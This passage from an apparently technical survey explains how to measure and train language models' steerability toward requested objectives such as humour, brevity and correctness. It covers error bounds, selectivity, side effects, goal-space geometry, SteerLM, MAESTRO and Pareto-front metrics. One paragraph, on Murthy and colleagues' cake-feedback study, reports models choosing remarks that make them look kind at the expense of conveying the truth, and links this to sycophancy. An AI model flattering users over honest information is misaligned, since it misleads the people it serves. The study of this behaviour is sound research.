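Qian and He split the statistical error into three parts. A test uses only some of the possible prompts, samples only some of the possible answers to each, and collects only a few verdicts on each answer from a judge that may change its mind. With $M$ prompts, $K$ answers per prompt and $L$ verdicts per answer, the total error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

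$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6/\delta)}{M}}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{KL}}\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term each for the prompts, the answers and the verdicts. For 1,000 prompts, 64 answers, one verdict each and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the terms are 0.098, 0.012 and 0.012, which add up to a possible error of about 0.12. Llama's gap of 0.221 on UltraFeedback is well above that. Qwen2.5-72B's gap of 0.122 and the difference between the two models are both about the same size as the possible error.

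The actual UltraFeedback test was smaller, with 300 prompts and three verdicts per answer, which raises the bound to 0.21. By that standard, even Llama's gap only just differs from zero, but the bound is very cautious because it has to hold for any distribution of utilities. Qian and He also estimated the error by repeatedly resampling their prompts, and got 95% intervals of about ±0.03 for both models. These intervals are a better guide to the precision of this test, and they leave both gaps well above zero.

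The bound is more useful for planning. Nearly all of the 0.12 comes from the number of prompts. Collecting one answer to each of 64,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.04 with the same total number of answers. In practice, too, extra answers per prompt changed the averages very little. Tülu's gap on GSM8K was 0.142 with one answer per problem and 0.139 with 64. Measuring the best of $N$ still requires several answers to each prompt, so a test of the shortfall can't use just one.

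Qian and He acknowledge that more verdicts do not correct a judge that is consistently wrong. Their results are also limited as evidence about stated objectives, because the conversational utility is a judge's preference for the response over a reference answer, and no user asked for humour or brevity. The "rational" reference is the average performance of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so Qwen2.5-72B could score slightly better than rational when it judged itself. To apply the method to "be funny", we would replace the judge's preference with a normalised humour score, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average with the best of the model's own samples.

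### What users can't reach by prompting

Even the best of many samples may understate what a model can write, because all of them come from one prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the limits of the model from the difficulty of steering it. Let $r^*_X$ be the highest reward that any output could earn from a particular user, $r^*_S$ the highest among outputs the model can produce, and $r(h)$ the reward of the output the user ends up with. Then

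$$r^*_X-r(h)=\underbrace{(r^*_X-r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}}+\underbrace{(r^*_S-r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

To measure the steerability gap alone, they sampled an output from a model, showed it to a user and asked the user to get the same model to produce it again. The model could certainly produce the target, so any failure had to come from the steering.

Users of ten image generators had five attempts at each target, and human raters found 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the improvement seems to have been luck. Given the same number of attempts, a language model that rewrote the user's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images achieved 52% of the users' improvement.

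A smaller test used five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users saw a news headline and a version of it rewritten in a particular style, and had to prompt the model to turn the first into the second. Raters were very satisfied with the result 17% of the time, and users' last attempts were not reliably better than their first.

This task is harder than most real requests. Users had to reproduce one particular headline without using its new words, whereas a reply can satisfy "be funny" in many ways. The low satisfaction rate therefore probably overstates how often users fail to get the humour they want. But the same separation applies to a stated objective, and a test can estimate part of the steerability gap by varying the wording. Suppose the best of 40 replies to "be funny" scores 0.8, and the best of 40 replies spread over four wordings of the request scores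 0.9. If that difference holds across many questions, the model can write funnier replies than it does when told to "be funny", and some of the shortfall is due to the prompt.

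## Whether the model favours the requested objective over the others

In the running example, "be funny" raised the humour score by two standard deviations. That alone doesn't show that the model followed the request, because "be correct" might have raised humour just as much, or "be funny" might have raised every score. Checking both possibilities takes a table with a row for each request and a column for each score. This one adds selectivity to the example's z-scores:

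| Request | Correctness | Humour | Brevity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be correct" | **0.5** | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| "Be funny" | −0.5 | **2.0** | 0.0 | 2.25 |
| "Be brief" | −0.25 | 0.0 | **2.0** | 2.125 |

The bold figures on the diagonal are the requested gains, and the other changes in score are side effects. If $z_{kj}$ is the change in objective $j$ after a request for objective $k$, and there are $K$ objectives, selectivity is

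$$S_k=z_{kk}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}z_{kj}$$

After the instruction "be funny", correctness fell by 0.5 and brevity stayed the same, an average change of −0.25. Selectivity is therefore 2.0 − (−0.25) = 2.25.

Suppose a second model's scores for correctness, humour and brevity all rise by 1.5 whatever the request. Its average requested gain is 1.5, the same as the first model's, but its selectivity is zero in every row. Any instruction may prompt this model to write better replies overall, or may add some feature to its replies that all three reward models overrate. Either way, its scores are no evidence that "be funny" and "be brief" have different effects on it.

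Selectivity increases when the other objectives get worse, which is why all three figures in the table are higher than the requested gains. Suppose one model responds to "be funny" with a rise of 1 in humour and a fall of 3 in correctness, while another gains 2 in humour and changes nothing else. The first has a selectivity of 2.5 and the second only 2.0, though hardly anyone would prefer the first model's replies. Opposite side effects also cancel out, so a rise of 1 in brevity and a fall of 1 in correctness look like no change. It therefore helps to report the average size of the side effects, ignoring their signs, next to selectivity. For the table, that average is 0.35 for "be correct", 0.25 for "be funny" and 0.125 for "be brief".

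Reading down a column gives a second check that doesn't depend on normalisation, because all the scores in a column come from the same reward model. If "be brief" had produced the funniest replies, it would have had the highest score in the humour column on any scale. Averaged over the whole table, the row and column calculations give the same selectivity, 1.74 here, because both subtract the average side effect from the average requested gain.

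### Twelve qualities, one request at a time

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fills in a table like this for 12 qualities, including concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, polite, efficient and impartial. The qualities come from what agents' prompts asked for in 127 papers on conversational agents. Just over half of the 342 agents in those papers had a prompt that named a single quality, so testing one request at a time matches common practice.

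The researchers gave GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B the first message of 200 conversations, half of them task-oriented chats with language models and half everyday dialogues. Each prompt named the topic and added one request, such as "Please be concise in your response", while the baseline prompt named only the topic. Qwen3-8B then compared each reply with a baseline reply on all 12 qualities, picking the one that showed each quality more strongly. The results are win rates from a language-model judge, not reward scores, and 50% means no change.

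Most requests had the intended effect, but many also affected other objectives. Replies to "be concise" beat the baseline on expertise only 25.6% of the time and on helpfulness only 23.2%, averaged over the three models. If the underlying scores were normally distributed, those would be falls of about 0.9 and 1.0 standard deviations. "Be efficient" also made replies much shorter, but it reduced helpfulness less, with a win rate of 33.8%.

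Several side effects were asymmetric. Requesting expertise made replies seem more efficient (66.0%), but requesting efficiency made them seem less expert (under 40%). Empathetic replies seemed more impartial than the baseline (57.6%), while impartial ones seemed less empathetic (40.1%). If the judge did not distinguish expertise from efficiency, scores for both would have risen or fallen together, so confusion between the two can't be the whole explanation.

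Reply length might explain the lopsided result. Requests for expertise usually made replies longer, and requests for efficiency made them shorter. A judge that scores longer replies higher on both expertise and efficiency would produce the same result. Cho and colleagues found that longer replies tended to win on social qualities such as friendliness and empathy. Reporting word counts alongside the scores, or comparing only replies of similar length, would help to show whether length is responsible.

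The researchers then picked five pairs of qualities where asking for one had clearly weakened the other, and asked for both at once ("be concise and expert"). Each cell in the table gives the win rate for the first quality, then the second.

| Pair and model | First requested | Second requested | Both requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert (Llama 3) | 81% / 28% | 48% / 71% | 48% / 71% |
| Efficient, helpful (Llama 3) | 53% / 29% | 59% / 60% | 39% / 95% |
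| Curious, empathetic (Llama 3) | 82% / 44% | 73% / 84% | 93% / 88% |
| Engaging, impartial (Qwen3) | 98% / 30% | 25% / 79% | 99% / 48% |
| Polite, efficient (Qwen3) | 70% / 44% | 22% / 52% | 98% / 64% |

The instruction "be efficient" worked poorly on Llama 3. It raised efficiency by only 3 percentage points, less than "be helpful" did, and lowered helpfulness by 21.

The effect of asking for both qualities varied widely between pairs. "Concise and expert" gave almost exactly the same results as "expert" alone, perhaps because, as Cho and colleagues suggest, sounding expert takes a minimum length. But "polite and efficient" scored higher on both qualities than either request alone. Reversing the order of the two words did not change the general pattern. Cho and colleagues also tried asking for one quality while adjusting the model's internal activations towards the other. This restored the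 damaged quality in most cases but tended to lose more of the requested one, and conciseness fell to 37%.

The researchers selected these five pairs for their side effects, so the pairs are not typical. The judge was a small model and was also one of the models under test. GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model of the three, showed only weak effects in task-oriented chats, so the side effects seen in Llama 3 may not occur in other models.

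Prompts can still have surprising side effects on newer models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of the advice that six models give on quitting smoking, tried a prompt meant to stop models from leaving out facts for some kinds of user. With Grok 4.3, the differences between age groups more than halved, as intended. But the total number of facts in its answers fell, although the prompt didn't mention the total. Grok's default answers were already long and full of facts, and the prompt compressed them too much. The prompt would still have passed a test that measured only consistency between users.

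### Side effects that no model could avoid

Some side effects are part of what the user asked for. A nine-word reply has no room for the details of how air scatters light, so "be brief" must eventually cost some completeness. Whether a particular loss was avoidable depends on which other replies were possible. Suppose a model could write only these three:

| Reply | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
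| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A model that switches from the baseline reply to A becomes both briefer and more correct, perhaps because A omits a rambling paragraph that contained a mistake. To be as brief as B, the model has to give up correctness, because no other reply is that short. So the two objectives conflict here only when the gain in brevity is large, and they may not conflict at all on another question.

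Researchers can test for this by sampling many replies. Suppose the typical reply to "be brief" scores half a standard deviation lower on correctness. If some samples are just as brief with no loss of correctness, and a second scorer agrees, the model could have avoided the side effect. If there are no such samples, the objectives may conflict, or the model may be unable to combine them. The results for "polite and efficient" are similar evidence. When asked for both, the model did better on both, so politeness didn't have to make its replies less efficient.

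Other side effects come from the scorers themselves. Lee and colleagues measure humour with a classifier trained to separate humorous text from other text, and they note that it scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. An instruction to be brief could therefore raise the humour score even if the reply contains no jokes, and a request for a careful explanation would probably lower it. These side effects would appear even if the model followed instructions perfectly. Errors that several reward models share could have a similar effect.

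The baseline replies give a rough idea of how large such effects should be. If humour and brevity scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of $\rho$ among baseline replies to the same question, replies that are $a$ standard deviations funnier than average are, on average, $\rho a$ standard deviations briefer. With a correlation of 0.5, replies two standard deviations funnier would be one standard deviation briefer on average. So if "be funny" raises humour by two standard deviations and brevity by about one, the rise in brevity is what the baseline correlation predicts. A rise of two in brevity would need another explanation, such as a tendency to answer requests for humour with one-liners.

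### Wrong distance and wrong direction

A request can also specify how much to change a quality of the text. A model can then err by changing that quality by the wrong amount or by changing other qualities. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues separate these errors geometrically. They score text with rules so that a reward model's mistakes aren't counted as the language model's.

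Their rules measure reading difficulty (based on word and sentence length), formality (based on parts of speech), variety of vocabulary, and word count. They rescale each measure so that the middle 95% of a collection of 8,303 texts runs from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space", with the source text at $\mathbf z_0$, the user's target at $\mathbf z^*$ and the model's rewrite at $\hat{\mathbf z}$. The steering error is the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the target, $\|\mathbf z^*-\hat{\mathbf z}\|$.

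With $\mathbf d=\mathbf z^*-\mathbf z_0$ for the requested change, the two parts of the error are

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{|(\mathbf z^*-\hat{\mathbf z})\cdot\mathbf d|}{\|\mathbf d\|^2},\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\|(\mathbf z^*-\hat{\mathbf z})_\perp\|}{\|\hat{\mathbf z}-\mathbf z_0\|}$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of the error at right angles to the requested change. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite overshot or fell short, as a share of the change that the user requested. Orthogonality is how far the rewrite moved sideways, as a share of its total movement.

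Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with formality left alone. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 for both. Difficulty is 0.1 short of a requested rise of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Both scores rose by 0.3, so the rewrite moved a total distance of 0.42. Orthogonality is the unrequested 0.3 rise in formality divided by that distance, or 0.71. The steering error, which is the distance between the rewrite's scores and the requested scores, is 0.32.

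The main test had 2,048 rewriting tasks, made from 64 source texts with 32 targets each. The sources included news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels. Each prompt asked for changes in three of the four qualities, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, as in "make this slightly longer, much more formal and easier to read". Chang and colleagues sampled the targets evenly, so unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

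The median steering error for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of each quality at random. The model's median orthogonality was 0.718, which corresponds to moving at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. At that angle, the sideways movement is about as large as the movement along the requested line. The two movements combine like the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, so 0.718 doesn't mean that 72% of the change was unwanted and 28% wanted.

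Larger models were better at judging how far to go, but their orthogonality was hardly better. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models tested showed the same pattern. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

Orthogonality measures side effects, but it also increases when a model makes only some of the requested changes. If a user asks for equal rises in length and formality and only length rises, the rewrite has moved at 45 degrees to the target, so orthogonality is 0.71. In the main test, every request included three of the four qualities, so some of the 0.718 may come from models making one requested change and neglecting another.

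Prompts that asked for harder text without mentioning formality provide a simpler comparison and better evidence of true side effects. Llama-3.3-70B usually made the text more formal as well. It also had more trouble with requests that went against this tendency, with a median error of 0.535 when asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions and 0.404 when asked to move them in the same direction. The two measures can vary independently, although hard texts tend to be formal. For example, long sentences full of "I" and "totally" are hard to read but informal.

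### Prompts, repeated attempts and training

Chang and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the errors. The first was to change the prompt. For the small Llama 3.1, they added an instruction not to change anything else, suggested specific edits, or asked the model to plan its edits before writing. Suggesting edits without the instruction to change nothing else reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. That instruction may have made the model too cautious about the changes the user wanted. Orthogonality stayed high with every wording.

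They also sampled several rewrites and kept the one closest to the target. With four attempts, the small Llama's median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one, and its orthogonality fell to 0.673. The small model could therefore write texts with fewer side effects but seldom did, so part of the problem is avoidable. Adding attempts reduced the median error slowly, by at most 0.031 per doubling. The selection used the same rules as the evaluation, so these results show what a user could achieve with a perfect scorer.

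Finally, they trained the small Llama by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, and gave higher rewards for lower steering error. To keep the problem simple, they used only difficulty and formality, and each training prompt asked for a change in one of them. The table shows average results on 1,024 new tasks of the same kind. Because each task requests a change in only one quality, orthogonality here measures only side effects.

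| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error worked better than picking the best of 128 attempts, but it didn't reduce side effects. The untrained model's orthogonality was low partly because it copied the source text word for word in 13% of the tasks, and a copy has no side effects. Its average miscalibration was 0.986, close to the score of exactly 1 it would have got by copying every time. After training, the model stopped copying and made much larger changes, with side effects that were only slightly larger in proportion.

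The results from the two partial rewards show the risk of judging models on one number. Side effects more than doubled when the reward counted only the requested quality. When it counted only side effects, the model missed its targets by more than it would have by leaving the texts unchanged.

Chang and colleagues also tested the model on prompts that asked for changes in both qualities, which it had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.114 higher when the two changes went in opposite directions than when they went in the same direction. After training, the gap was only 0.005, which they take as a sign that the model had learned to control the qualities independently. But the gap closed mostly because the model got worse on the easier, same-direction requests, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On the opposite-direction requests, it fell only from 0.330 to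 0.317.

One of the trained model's rewrites shows that rules can also create side effects. The prompt asked for a less formal version of a news story, and the model added phrases such as "totally getting roasted". The formality score fell because the rule counts adverbs and interjections as informal. But the added words also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6. A human reader might well find the new version easier. When the researchers asked a language-model judge which of two versions was harder to read, its answer matched the formula's 73% of the time. Agreement was 84% for length and 67% for variety of vocabulary.

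### Where the model starts

In the running example, "be correct" might have produced only a small gain because the model is worse at following requests for correctness, or because its baseline replies were already nearly as correct as it could make them. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure designed to address this problem.

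The researchers used personas, such as agreeable, open or willing to let the ends justify the means. In each prompt, they gave a model one or more principles to follow, such as the importance of doing a thorough job, then asked whether it would make some other statement, allowing only yes or no as an answer. The statements came labelled with the trait they express, so the researchers could score the answers without a reward model or a judge.

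For each trait, they estimated a distribution $p$ for how likely the model was to answer in line with the trait when the prompt gave it no principles. They did the same after $k$ principles in favour of the trait, which gives $p_k^+$, and worked out the extremes $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$, where every answer fits the trait or goes against it. The steerability index is

$$\gamma_k^+=\frac{W(p,\hat p^+)-W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}$$

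Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The numerator is how much closer the principles brought the model to the extreme, and the denominator is the distance between the two extremes. A second index measures movement in the other direction.

The defaults were often far from neutral. On openness, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered so close to one extreme that it had almost no room to move further. The models also moved more easily in one direction than in the other. With a single principle, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, while IBM's Granite 7B moved 0.05 towards and 0.16 away. Adding principles usually helped, but on some traits a model moved less with more of them. All six models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

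Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the room available, but the formula divides by the whole range. If a model already gives agreeable answers about 90% of the time, principles that raise this to 100% use all the available room, yet the index is only about 0.1. A model that goes from 50% to 70% scores about 0.2 after using less than half of its room. A low index can therefore mean that the model resists the principles or that it already behaved as they require. Dividing by $W(p,\hat p^+)$ instead would distinguish these cases, unless hardly any room remains.

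The same ambiguity affects the requested gain. Asking for less of each objective as well as more is a simple way to investigate it. If "be serious" lowers humour by 0.2 and "be funny" raises it by 2.0, the model's default is close to the serious end. If neither "be correct" nor "guess quickly" changes correctness on a set of easy questions, the questions are probably a poor test of that objective. Miehling and colleagues scored each model only on the trait the principles concerned, so their results don't show whether, for example, making a model more agreeable also makes it less open.

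Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied two objectives that conflict in everyday life, being informative and being kind. Their scenarios came from an earlier study of politeness in people. In one, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tastes. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model picks one of eight remarks, which are four descriptions and their negations. Some prompts named no goal, while others asked the model to give informative feedback, make the person feel good, or balance the two.

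The researchers explained the choices with a formula from cognitive science, in which a speaker picks remark $u$ for true opinion $s$ with probability

$$P(u\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}]\big)$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is higher when a listener could work out the true rating from the remark, and the social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is higher when the remark implies a better rating. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ is higher when the remark makes the speaker appear to hold a particular balance between honesty and kindness, $\phi$, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The $\omega$ weights set how much each utility counts, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best remark. Murthy and colleagues fitted these parameters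 to the choices of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

In all three model families, $\phi$ fell sharply when the prompt asked for kindness and rose sharply when it asked for information. These shifts were in the expected directions, but much larger than in the human study, where $\phi$ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative and 0.37 for those trying to be kind. A stronger response to the request isn't necessarily better, because people who were trying to be kind still conveyed a fair amount about the cake, and a model that shifts too far towards kindness leaves out information the listener could have had.

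Asking the models to be kind lowered the weight on information, as expected, but it mainly raised the presentational weight rather than the social one. This suggests that the models chose remarks more to make the speaker look kind than to make the baker feel good. Murthy and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. However, the distinction depends heavily on the formula, because a remark that makes the speaker look kind usually flatters the cake too.

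With no goal in the prompt, the models already leaned strongly towards information, especially the versions that reason before answering. Asking them to balance information and kindness therefore moved them away from information and towards the middle. A researcher who scored only informativeness might mistake this shift for ignoring half of the request. The models also had to pick from eight fixed remarks. A model free to write its own sentence could be both informative and kind, for example by mentioning the salt and praising the icing.

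## Training models to obey objectives and weights

A prompt can only draw on what a model already associates with words such as "funny" or "80%". Training can give those words a more definite effect. Developers can train the model on many requests paired with fitting responses, or reward it when its response scores well on whatever the prompt asked for. Chang and colleagues used the second method on a small scale when they trained a model to reduce its steering error.

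### Target scores in the prompt

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model to imitate labelled responses. People rate responses on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. That model then labels a much larger collection of responses, which the language model learns to reproduce from prompts that include the labels. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and used labels from 0 to 4, so a user who wants jokes would set humour to 4. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes an optional last round in the original method, in which the model trains on its own responses.

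Nothing in the main training step checks whether new responses earn the ratings in the prompt, as Wang and colleagues point out in their work on HelpSteer2. Their revised version, SteerLM 2.0, has the model sample several responses and shifts probability towards the ones that fit the request. It aims for the distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(y\mid x,a)\propto P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the prompt contains no ratings, and $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the response earns the ratings $a$. Suppose a model jokes in 10% of its replies, and a joke has a 90% chance of a 4 for humour while any other reply has a 10% chance. If asked for a 4, the ideal model would joke only half the time.

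Researchers still use SteerLM-style labels for comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a small model on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels in each prompt.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ratings with target scores from several reward models. The method needs only supervised fine-tuning of one model, and took about 10% of the computing time of a reinforcement-learning alternative. Choosing the targets is difficult because some combinations are impossible to reach. For example, a prompt might specify 0.9 for both correctness and humour when no reply to the question can score above 0.6 on both.

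In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise other models' answers. Each training example pairs a worse answer with a better one and names the objectives on which the second is better. To test the effect of naming an objective, they told the model to improve answers from Llama 2 70B on one of four objectives (instruction following, helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness) or on all four. GPT-4 then scored every version from 0 to 10 on each objective.

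Asking for better instruction following gave the best scores on that objective, but it also clearly raised the other three. Asking for all four did about as well on honesty as asking for honesty alone. The reviser responded to the request, but much of the improvement seems to have been general. GPT-4 may also have trouble telling honesty from truthfulness, which would make those two scores move together.

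### Weights in the prompt

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, uses preference weights instead of target scores, as in their example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a set of weights, such as 0.8 and 0.2.
2. Write them at the start of the prompt as percentages, followed by a description of each objective and an instruction to favour the higher weight when objectives conflict.
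3. Have the model answer a question.
4. Score the answer with one reward model per objective, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make answers with high totals more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

The same answer can earn different rewards under different prompts. If a refusal scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, it earns 1.4 when the prompt weights harmlessness at 80% and helpfulness at 20%, and −0.4 when those weights are reversed. The model can therefore only do well by adjusting its answers to the weights in the prompt.

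The totals use raw scores, so an objective whose scores are more spread out counts for more than its percentage suggests.

MAESTRO differs from earlier methods in its first step. Those methods drew the weights from a fixed distribution, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of numbers that add up to 1 and has one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. With two objectives, setting both parameters to 0.5 mostly gives lopsided weights, setting both to 1 makes every split equally likely, and setting both to 5 mostly gives splits near 50/50. Of these settings, 5 worked best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness but worst when they were humour and helpfulness, so no single setting was best for both pairs.

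MAESTRO changes the distribution during training. Before each update, it draws eight sets of weights, has the model answer a question under each, and estimates how the average weighted score would change if each $\alpha_i$ rose. If $g_i$ is that estimate, the update is

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. A parameter shrinks if raising it would have led to easier weights, so training moves towards the weights on which the model scores worst. For this step only, MAESTRO replaces raw scores with a smoothed version of their rank within the batch, which stops the objective with the largest numbers from dominating.

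Lee and colleagues focus on the worst case because an average can hide it. Suppose 10% of weight settings are hard. A change that gains one point on the easy settings and loses one on the hard ones raises the average by 0.8 points, so training on the average would favour the change.

### The Pareto front and hypervolume

Suppose a trained model gets these average scores under three prompts:

| Prompt | Correctness | Humour |
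|---|---|---|
| "100% correct" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "50% correct, 50% funny" | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| "100% funny" | 0.3 | 0.8 |

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so they form the model's Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where the model can't improve on one objective without doing worse on the other. A fourth prompt that scored 0.6 and 0.5 would not be on the front, because the 50/50 prompt beats it on both.

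Hypervolume reduces a front to one number. With two objectives, it is the area that the front covers above a reference point, here zero on both. Each result covers a rectangle from the reference point to its own scores, and overlapping areas count once. Moving along the correctness axis, the front is 0.8 high up to 0.3, 0.6 high up to 0.7, and 0.2 high up to 0.9:

$$0.3\times0.8+0.4\times0.6+0.2\times0.2=0.52$$

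A larger hypervolume means better trade-offs, but it doesn't show that the model obeys the weights. If "100% correct" produced the jokes and "100% funny" produced the careful explanations, the hypervolume would still be 0.52. A model that ignored the weights and always scored 0.75 on both objectives would have a higher hypervolume, 0.56.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report the average weighted score, which multiplies the results by the weights requested in the prompt. In the example, the obedient model scores 0.78 and the one with the prompts reversed scores 0.38. But the model that ignores the weights scores 0.75, so this measure barely separates it from the obedient one.

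### What MAESTRO achieved

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. The table gives results on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful questions. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train one model per objective and blend the models' parameters, while Panacea builds the objective weights into a model's parameters. The lowest weighted score is each method's score at the weight setting where it did worst.

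| Method | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Lowest weighted score, harmless and helpful | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | 20.1 |

MAESTRO matched or beat a set of models trained separately for each of 11 weight settings, which took 102 GPU hours to train. Its advantage over Bone Soups nearly disappeared on a summarisation task, where MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47.

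One BeaverTails question asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, MAESTRO's model listed deer, ducks and other game. With the weight split equally between helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

The method for choosing weights may be flawed, because a low weighted score doesn't prove that the model needs more training at those weights. The best achievable score is lower at some weights than at others. In the example above, it is 0.9 for pure correctness and 0.8 for pure humour, but only 0.65 at 50/50. A procedure that selects weights with low scores would therefore keep returning to 50/50 even if the model were already perfect. Measuring how far the model falls short of the best achievable score would avoid this, but would take more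 work.

### Whether scores follow the weights

A more direct test of obedience raises the weight on one objective in steps and checks that the reply's score on that objective rises too. A model that always chose the best reply for the stated weights would pass. If raising the weight on humour made it switch to a less funny reply, the new reply would have to be more correct to compensate. But correctness now counts for less relative to humour than it did before, when the same advantage wasn't enough to make that reply the best.

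Six weight settings give 15 pairs to compare. If the humour scores are 0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 as the weight rises, 14 of the 15 pairs are in the right order. The range of the scores should accompany this count, because scores that rose only from 0.500 to 0.505 could also be in perfect order. The number of samples should too, since a small reversal may be chance.

Scores don't have to rise evenly with the weights. If the three results in the example were the only replies available, the best choice would remain the first until humour had a third of the weight, then the second until it had two thirds, and the third after that.

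Changing the weights may also have little effect when the objectives barely conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Agreement was 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a strong conflict, but 44% for the two summarisation objectives. When they used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's responses were nearly identical at every weight, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. Flat scores in that setting are therefore little evidence of whether a model follows the weights.

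### Preference pairs, tokens and decoding

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents MO-ODPO, which also writes weights into the prompt but trains on pairs of replies. The model writes two replies to the same weighted prompt. Reward models score both replies to the question, without the weights as input, and the reply with the higher weighted total is preferred. Training then raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the other's.

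Suppose reply A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and reply B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A wins 0.70 to 0.50 when helpfulness has 80% of the weight and harmlessness has 20%, and B wins 0.80 to 0.40 when the weights are swapped. A model trained on such pairs learns to use the weights. If A were better on both objectives, it would win whatever the weights were, and the model would learn nothing about them from the pair.

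The method therefore needs a model whose replies already vary in the right ways. Gupta and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 and got results spread evenly across 11 weight settings, but only with a suitable distribution of training weights. With a poor choice, the model could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between, or it wrote nearly the same summary at every setting. When Lee and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 7B, the results stayed clustered together across weight settings. They attribute this to their smaller model and lighter training rather than to the method.

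Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, put no numbers in the prompt, on the grounds that language models often misread fine numerical differences. They build ten utility functions, each combining the reward scores differently. For every training response, they find the function that ranks it highest relative to other responses, and add a token for that function to the prompt. The model learns what kind of response goes with each token. The user's preference then determines which token is used.

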